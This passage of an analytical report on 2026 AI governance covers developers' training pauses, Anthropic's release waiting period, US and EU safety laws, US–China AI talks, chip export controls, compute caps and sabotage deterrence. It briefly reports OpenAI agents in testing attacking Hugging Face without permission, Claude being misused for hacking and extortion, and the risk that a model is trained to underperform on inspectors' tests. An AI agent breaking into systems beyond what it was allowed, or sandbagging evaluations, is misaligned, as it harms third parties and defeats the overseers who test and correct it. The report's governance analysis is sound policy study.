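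Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety concerns. On 22 November Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, sounded more worried. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as finding it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". He called it lazy to assume that superintelligence was inevitable and that the only task was to make it safe, and said the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path".

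Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) notes that Wang named no specific changes. He also did not say whether Meta was on the path he criticised. The next day he defended Meta's record, saying that the company had delayed Muse for months and that Zuckerberg wanted all laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of to develop AI that improves itself. Zuckerberg's proposal could limit developers if someone measured how they used their computing power. It also suits Meta, which has billions of users and trails Anthropic and OpenAI in the most capable models.

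Earlier on the day Wang's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more definite proposal. He wanted developers to agree on limits that none would cross until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he didn't specify a first limit or a starting date. Altman backed him.

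The missing number matters a great deal, if Barrett and Dannenberg's results with unknown thresholds are any guide. An agreed limit could help even if nobody knew exactly where the danger began, because each company would know what the others expected of it. But perplexity would be an imperfect basis for that limit, because two models that predict text equally well may differ in how well they hack or how reliably they follow instructions. Developers would also have to agree on the test text, or each could choose text that gave its own model a favorable score.

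### A delay without an accident

Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and Claude Fable 5.2 later in the autumn. Amodei had never promised to stop releasing models, but an observer in those weeks could not have distinguished Anthropic's pacing from its normal operations.

On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had taken a more costly step by postponing the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. The company wanted time to protect the new model against theft and improve its behaviour. It had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a report hostile to the plan, relays his statement that no incident had prompted the training delay and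 that Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied by January.

Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a typical lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of that lead, and OpenAI's 11-day pause was about an eighth. The comparison is rough, since a company can do a lot of other useful work while one training run is on hold.

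| Step | What the company gave up | How long | What rivals were doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some training of coming models, and its largest planned run | Two weeks for most of it, longer for the largest run | Anthropic was also making repairs |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | OpenAI was also making repairs |
| OpenAI, September | Training and most tool use for its best models | 11 days | Google announced Gemini 4 |
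| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | One release | About seven weeks, until GPT-6.2 | Google released several Gemini 4 models |
| Anthropic, November | The start of its next model, and general releases | At least six weeks for training | OpenAI and Google had both just released new models |

Anthropic's November delay comes closest to meeting the standard. It required a real sacrifice, no accident forced it, and it lasted longer than most of the other pauses. It does worst on the third condition. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and nothing suggests that it slowed down to match. The releases clearly show that the race continued, but they don't prove that Google took advantage of anyone's restraint, because it may have planned them long before.

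Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. When it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

A fixed wait slows a fast process proportionally more than a slow one. If each generation of AI takes 120 days to build the next, a 14-day wait makes the cycle 12% longer. If better AI cut the building time to 20 days, the same wait would make the cycle 70% longer. Even if building took no time, a 14-day wait would allow no more than about 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. The rule therefore slows Anthropic little today and would restrain it most in the situation Amodei fears. The rule has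 a gap, however, because the previous model can keep working on the next one during the wait.

### Whether the warnings are self-serving

Critics could easily attribute Anthropic's warnings to its share sale. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists readings of the September essay that range from a marketing ploy before the sale to a proposal that doesn't go nearly far enough. Quartz had already said that the January essay read partly as "a positioning statement". Calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and investors may notice the claim of power more than the warning.

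Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that large developers with many lawyers would end up writing rules that keep others out. He adds that Amodei worries at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. This second objection resembles Caplan's warning about world government on a smaller scale, and a law could partly address it by allowing appeals to a court and setting a date on which the powers expire.

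The suspicion that the proposals serve to keep rivals out fits some of them better than others. Audits and permanent evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its income than a large one. A waiting period would instead hold back the leader while followers caught up if, like Anthropic's own, it applied only to models that advance the frontier. Agreed limits on the most capable models could help the leader if they kept rivals from overtaking it, but they too would restrict the leader first.

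Self-interest doesn't make a warning false. A company that made nicotine patches had an interest in saying that smoking was harmful, and it was right. Actions that cost money are better evidence than motives, which outsiders can't check. Postponing a training run costs far more than writing an essay or agreeing with one, though Anthropic may offset some of the expense by improving its reputation, and it has published no estimate of what the delay costs.

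A more damaging criticism applies even if Amodei is sincere. He says that trying to lead on safety works better from the front of the race, but admits that staying in front speeds up the field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* replies that Anthropic's example then draws other companies into competing on capabilities as well as safety, which is a bad trade if even Anthropic's best practices are inadequate. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, but the essay points out that he doesn't explain how the company would find this out. The pledge that Anthropic dropped in February had at least tied a pause to a stated condition.

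### Promises and laws

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes it as self-regulation. A company that broke it would not be fined, though it would be embarrassed and might anger the president.

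Legislators have made other rules compulsory.

| Rule | What it asks of the largest developers | What happens if they refuse | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal controls, outside auditors, a board committee | No legal penalty | Signed September 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
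| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan, report critical incidents within 15 days | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | January 2027 |

Illinois has its own measure for frontier developers, SB 315. The European Commission has by far the strongest powers. It can demand information, examine a model directly, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It could fine a company with a turnover of $40 billion up to $1.2 billion. A fine of $3 million would be negligible for OpenAI, which was seeking money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

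None of these laws requires a developer to slow down. They mostly require it to write down its precautions, follow them and report failures, so they constrain a company less if it has promised little. The critic of Amodei's second essay doubts that such documents are hard to game, and says Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law and keeps another as its real policy. The laws are also weaker before a release than after one. The EU's duties apply to models on the market and exempt those still used only for research, though California does require regular summaries of the risks from models that a developer uses internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so these early stages matter as much as how customers use a model.

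Voluntary promises can give outsiders access to laboratories sooner, but companies can interpret them as they please. Anthropic says it has begun working with embedded evaluators. According to the same critic, Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators less access than employees have, because the companies have trade secrets to protect and full access is expensive and inconvenient. These concerns are reasonable, and they arose within three months of the promise. Amodei himself thinks nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. He wants a federal law that would let states go further and keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness.

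### What the record supports

The incentive view explains most of what developers did in 2026. They stopped after their own agents had embarrassed them, started again within days or weeks, and shelved a product that also had commercial faults. Anthropic gave up a pledge when it looked likely to become expensive. The view doesn't explain Anthropic's November delay as well, which no accident had prompted and which came while competitors were releasing models. Its supporters can say that Anthropic delayed to improve its reputation, but they would then need to explain why the other companies, which also want good reputations, did not do the same.

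People who expect institutions to learn can point to better monitoring, wider reporting and a second incident at OpenAI that did less damage than the first. This learning was quick because the accidents were small and left records, and it happened mostly inside the companies. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it takes effect more than a year later. In that time, OpenAI went from having no model rated "critical" to selling two.

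Several of the people building the technology called for restraint before a catastrophe, and some of them gave something up, which weakens the strongest form of the claim that power has outrun wisdom. But they kept selling models whose dangers they had themselves rated as extreme. The year's events only indirectly support the case for much stronger control. Developers that wanted to slow down could not make Google or Meta join them, but no government had yet tried to make anyone slow down. A national law is the obvious thing to try before a global authority. The Democrats' gains in November's midterm elections make such a law more likely, though Trump opposes broad restrictions.

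This evidence covers only a few months and a handful of companies, and in many cases it comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's delay, the longest voluntary one with a known length, is still under way. In January the company must either begin training its next model or extend the delay, and by then it will know whether its rivals have used the time to pull ahead.

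## Whether rival governments can prevent catastrophic misuse of AI

Governments can force companies to hold back when they will not do so voluntarily, and nearly all developers of the most capable models are in the United States or China. But those two governments are rivals, and each expects AI to make its country richer and better armed.

Rival governments face two tasks. The first is to keep terrorists and criminals from using AI to kill on a large scale. None of them gains if a cult releases a pathogen, so they share an interest in stopping it. In Barrett's terms this is a weakest-link problem, because attackers can use whichever country guards its models and laboratories worst. The second task is mutual restraint, which requires the governments themselves to give up some military or economic advantage. This is harder because a government that holds back alone may lose something it badly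 wants.

Hacking falls somewhere between the two. Western officials have long accused Russia of tolerating criminal gangs that extort money only from foreigners. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, with the AI doing most of the work. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded. A promise to keep such tools from criminals would require governments to restrict abilities that their own spies use, so pathogens are a better place to start.

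### How much AI helps an attacker

Criminals already use AI. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, and demand ransoms. There is much less evidence about whether AI helps people make biological weapons. No attacker is publicly known to have made one with AI's help, and an experiment that could settle the question would be unethical.

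*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted harmless tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5.2% of the people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference of one person.

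The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have helped considerably or not at all. The trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, but it would have needed about 320 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%.

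The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn ordinary novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence against a modest effect. It provides little evidence about trained biologists or later models, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of models from 2026.

For models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's Astra models, the public depends mostly on what developers report about their own tests. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's "critical" ratings for its Astra models are for hacking.

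Anthropic's finding concerns a different kind of attacker from the novices in the trial. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet in 1993 it sprayed a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax over part of Tokyo. Such groups are far rarer than amateurs, but each starts much closer to success. The two results can both be right, since the novices gained little while a few capable groups may have gained more. Governments already have some practice at watching these groups.

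### A lead of four months

A company can refuse dangerous requests and close suspicious accounts only while its model runs on computers the company controls. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with the hardware can retrain it to stop refusing, and nobody can recall the copies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best models with published parameters were about four months behind the best models overall.

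Controls that bind only the leading developers delay the spread of a dangerous ability by about four months. If legislators start writing a law when the ability first appears and take a year to pass it, open-weight models will on average have had the ability for eight months by the time the law takes effect.

Slowing only the leaders would shorten the delay. If the leaders moved at half speed, open-weight developers who kept their current pace would catch up in eight months. It would probably take somewhat longer, because some of them improve their models by training them on the leaders' answers. The four-month figure is an average across general abilities, and an open-weight model can match the leaders at mathematics while lagging well behind in biology.

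A four-month delay helps more against cyberattacks than against biological threats. Software companies that get a powerful model first can use it to find and repair many of their own flaws before attackers have an equivalent. Health ministries cannot build vaccine factories in four months, so governments have to use the delay to finish work they began earlier, such as requiring every DNA supplier to screen its orders.

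Open-weight developers can take precautions of their own. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material relevant to biological weapons from the training data of some fairly small models. The models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge. A filtered model could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, but unlike most trained refusals, the protection from filtering survives publication of the model's weights.

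Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, including GLM, which Hugging Face turned to after the July attack. American and European companies publish them too. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can prevent misuse of open-weight models alone, so the open-weight lag is one of the strongest practical reasons for them to talk.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

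Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), talks planned for September would be the first American–Chinese dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. When Xi visited Washington that month, the two governments set up a channel for warning each other about incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

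The United States and China published separate but almost identical texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI". The difference is harmless in itself, but it is a poor sign because the two governments will later have to agree on what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

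On 10 November, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences.

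Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Back in the United States, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, points out that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must always remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions.

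Trump and Xi could put commitments in writing when they wanted to. *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (News, 2026) reports that on the same day they and Putin jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". There was also a precedent on AI, since President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, observes that Bessent's version of the Trump-Xi agreement covers far more operations but leaves open what human involvement requires. A commander might have to confirm each strike, or might only have to approve the whole operation. Even confirming each strike could involve little scrutiny, since an officer who approves a hundred targets in an hour has an average of 36 seconds for each.

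Trump said that he and Xi thought safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" would be a good thing, but when reporters asked what that meant, he said the two had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz. He also opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for cooperation. Xi risks little by calling for cooperation while the United States is refusing it, so it is hard to know how much inspection China would accept.

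The understanding on military decisions covers the actions of the two countries' armed forces, so it would not stop a terrorist. Only the dialogue and the incident channel are relevant to misuse by private groups. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami. The summit is scheduled for 14 and 15 December, according to TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026).

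### The United Nations

Most countries are not part of these talks, though a pandemic or a large cyberattack would affect them too. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that include them, both limited to non-military uses of AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and publish a yearly assessment of the evidence on AI. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is scheduled to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

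In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel cannot inspect laboratories or give orders. It would be valuable because it would give governments an account of the danger that did not come from Washington, Beijing or a company with a financial stake in AI. A finding signed by American and Chinese scientists could also help persuade each government that the other takes the danger seriously, but it won't persuade a government that rejects the panel from the start.

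### Six routes

Governments and researchers have proposed stronger steps. They differ most in what each side must be able to find out about the other.

| Route | What the parties must check | How they could check it | What happens to a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Whether serious incidents go unreported | Comparing reports with what victims and spies find | Embarrassment, and less trust in its next message |
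| Shared testing standards | Whether developers test the model they actually release | Joint tests, or repeat tests of published models | The other side publishes its results or stops sharing |
| Compute cap or treaty | Where AI chips are and what they compute | Chip registers, inspections, satellites, power records | Sanctions, and in one draft, force |
| International agency | Whether each country enforces the agreed rules | Audits of national regulators, or inspectors on site | Loss of trade, or a report to the Security Council |
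| Chip export controls | Who really uses the chips | Licences and checks on customers | Penalties and loss of supply |
| Threat of sabotage | Whether a rival is close to a decisive lead | Espionage | An attack on its project |

### Telling the other side

An incident channel requires the least from the two governments. It is useful mainly when an accident might look like an attack. If an American AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese power station, a quick message from Washington could keep Beijing from retaliating.

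Washington would have to know about an AI incident before it could report it to Beijing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government needs a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on a threshold for sharing reports, and probably employ technical staff to share them. The July attack shows why domestic reporting comes first. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that the agents were probably its own. California's law would allow it another 15 days to report the attack.

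It is also difficult to set the threshold for when one government should message the other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accident that closes a hospital. OpenAI had to warn so many organisations about its agents in 2026 that Triolo's trigger might have produced frequent messages, while Chan's might have produced none.

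When a government says nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it has nothing to report, does not know what happened, or is hiding an attack it ordered. A communication channel between governments also fails if nobody answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Still, a channel gives an honest government a way to explain itself, and a government that sent a false message would lose credibility in a later crisis.

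### Testing the same models

Shared testing standards could do more to stop terrorists. If both governments used the same tests to check whether models can help with weapons, they could agree on which models no company should publish without further precautions. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, cooperation collapsed when participants didn't know where the danger began, and joint tests could reduce that uncertainty for AI.

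Open-weight models make part of the checking easier, because American and Chinese institutes can each download the other country's models and test them without asking permission. If the two governments asked developers to filter dangerous material out of training text, each could test the other country's published models to see whether that knowledge was missing. Closed models are harder to check, because inspectors would need assurance that the company had shown them the version it meant to sell and had not trained it to do badly on the test.

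The governments would have to keep some of their test questions secret, since a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon is partly a guide to making one. They could still compare scores and methods, and each could write its own most sensitive questions. If a developer published a dangerous model anyway, the other government could expose it, but by then the model would be on thousands of computers. So models have to be tested before release, which Bessent said he expected the two sides to discuss.

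### A limit on computing power

A treaty could go further and limit the training of new models. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about advanced AI for two decades, published a draft called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run above 10²⁴ calculations. That limit is about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so the treaty would ban training runs of a size that companies completed years ago. People could keep using existing models.

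To enforce the limit, the parties would move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip in 2023, into registered sites that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of full speed would need about five years to do 10²⁴ calculations, so smaller clusters pose little risk of exceeding the limit.

Governments can count advanced chips to monitor each other's AI development, because only a few companies can make them, thousands of them together need as much power as a town, and satellites can see large data centres. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip should occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a log of the training run, and inspectors could repeat short stretches of it to see whether the results matched. If a country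 diverted 1% of its declared chips to forbidden work, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of the diverted chips, but it would not find chips that the country never declared.

The limit would also weaken as researchers found ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ calculations in two years would achieve what takes 8 × 10²⁴ today. MIRI's draft therefore also bans some research. This ban is the hardest part of the draft to verify, since a few people can do such research with pens and a whiteboard. The draft would rely on interviews, whistleblower protection, and intelligence gathering. It allows members to respond to a dangerous violation with measures up to sabotage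 and the destruction of facilities.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Both governments would have to give up the economic gains they expect from better models, and the Shenzhen talks did not even produce a definition. The draft is still useful because it shows how much a real halt would require. A treaty could set a much higher limit, so that the parties would give up less and only future models would be restrained.

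A cap on computing power for AI would only partly protect against terrorists. It would keep developers from building newer and more dangerous models, including open-weight ones, but models already published would remain available. An attacker can run a published model on a handful of chips, well below any limit that inspectors could enforce.

### An agency

The leaders of OpenAI suggested in 2023 that the most capable AI might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI agency built on that model would have difficulty enforcing its rules against the United States and China, the two countries it would most need to restrain. When the atomic agency's inspectors find a violation, it can only report to the Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

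*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an agency that would certify countries instead of companies, by checking whether national regulators enforce agreed standards. Members could then refuse to buy products that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries chips. They could do this without the Security Council's permission, and the ozone treaty used trade restrictions in much the same way. The penalty would be severe for a small country that sheltered a careless laboratory, but the threat would be less credible against the United States or China, because most members depend on trade with them.

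Such an agency is better suited to dealing with the weakest-link problem than with the rivalry. It could help poorer countries screen DNA orders and train inspectors, and strong countries would have reason to pay for this. It could begin that work without first settling how to punish a superpower.

### Following the chips

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, without China's consent. Chinese companies could still rent the same computing power from data centres in other countries, because American officials had advised that selling computation as a service was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a new rule against such rentals and the disagreement it caused within the American government.

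The US rule on remote access to AI chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because American officials think traders there are more likely to pass chips on.

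In practice, companies do most of the checking. An exporter must keep records of how a data centre screens its customers, including who ultimately owns them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre changes whom it serves. If a data centre will not give information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A country that tolerates evasion may face import restrictions. These checks rely on records, and a determined buyer can set up a company whose real owner does not appear in them.

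The limit still allows a lot of computing. Running at 40% of full speed, 750 H100s would pass MIRI's cap in about 39 days, but would need more than two years to train a model on the scale of GPT-4. The rule adds up computing power across linked data centres, so a company might avoid the limit by renting from several unlinked ones.

Chip controls are meant to hold back a rival state. They slow the training of large models, including the Chinese open-weight models that criminals might later use, so they may lengthen the four-month lag a little. But they cannot stop a terrorist from running a model that is already public.

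### Whether to deny chips to autocracies

Amodei makes one of the strongest cases for these controls in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that an autocracy with the most powerful AI could watch its whole population, tailor propaganda to each person and command armies of autonomous weapons, and perhaps never lose power. He considers chips the greatest bottleneck. China is years behind in making the best chips in quantity, and he expects those years to decide who leads, so he thinks denying it chips now would do more than almost any other measure. Caplan's fear of a tyranny that nobody can remove supports this argument, because people could not recover from the harm and learn from it.

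A larger lead could also let American companies be more careful. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' race model, doubling the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.6 would cut its chance of causing a disaster from 70% to 40%. But this helps only if the closest rival is Chinese. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are months apart, each will still be racing the other two, however far behind China falls. Amodei's argument therefore also requires an agreement among American companies or a law that slows them all.

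The objection is that the controls create a security dilemma. American officials call them defensive, but they work by making China weaker, and no Chinese leader could safely assume that the United States would use its lead gently. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese commentators thought further curbs would push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Bessent's account partly supports this view. He said Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they could still buy under licence, as they tried to build their own supply, though he thought they were probably many years behind.

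Chinese commentators have an interest in saying that the controls will fail, just as American officials have an interest in saying that they work. China was trying to make its own advanced chips long before 2022, so the controls did not create that ambition, though they probably made it more urgent. They also did not prevent talks, since Xi received Trump on the day the new rule took effect. The objection is stronger on verification. If China makes its own chips at home, foreign companies will no longer have records of where those chips go, and verifying any later treaty will depend much more on China's consent to inspections.

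If the United States uses the time gained by its export controls only to extend its lead, China has good reason to treat the controls as part of an attack. The United States could instead offer to relax some of them in return for inspections, as it relaxed sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal. But it later left that deal, so China would want concessions that the next president could not easily reverse.

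The argument about autocracies matters less for terrorism. China's government would suffer from an engineered pandemic as other governments would, and it doesn't need American chips to screen DNA orders or test a model before release. The American and Chinese governments can cooperate on these safeguards while still quarrelling about chips.

### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) assume that the great powers will not trust each other. They argue that no state would let a rival gain complete dominance through AI, and that each could prevent it by sabotage. A government might first spy on a rival's project, then damage it covertly, then hack its data centres or power supply, and as a last resort bomb them. Knowing this, no state would try for dominance. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured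 destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes the situation fairly well.

The main attraction of threatening sabotage is that it needs no treaty or inspectors. In the earlier arms-race game without a shared danger, a government gets 4 by racing alone and 3 if both hold back. If successful sabotage would cut the racer's payoff to 2, racing stops being worthwhile once the chance of success is more than one half. A government could lower that chance by building data centres underground, spreading the work among many sites or keeping copies of its models.

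The rival also has to know when to act. Unlike a missile launch, an AI project's move towards dominance is gradual, and nobody knows which advance would be decisive. Suppose a real bid for dominance is under way in 5% of years, and spies detect 90% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Only about a third of their alarms would be genuine. A government that acted on every alarm would mostly be attacking ordinary research, but if it waited for proof, it might act too late.

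Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments make clear their intentions and how they would escalate, and keep data centres away from cities. These measures would reduce the danger but not remove it. The threat of sabotage puts rivals close to the worst of Jervis's four worlds, where striking first is the best protection and a defensive project looks like an offensive one. A government expecting sabotage would hide its work, and its rivals would then see the secrecy as evidence of a bid for dominance. Inspections and a channel for communicating about incidents would make the threat of sabotage less dangerous, because a state that was holding back could show that it was.

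Sabotage also doesn't work against small groups, which have no data centre worth attacking. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and treat terrorism separately. To prevent it, they want governments to track AI chips, protect the parameters of dangerous models from theft and require safeguards in the models that companies offer to the public. They compare this to keeping fissile material and pathogens out of terrorists' hands. Each government can do most of this without waiting for its rivals, but it remains exposed if any of them is careless.
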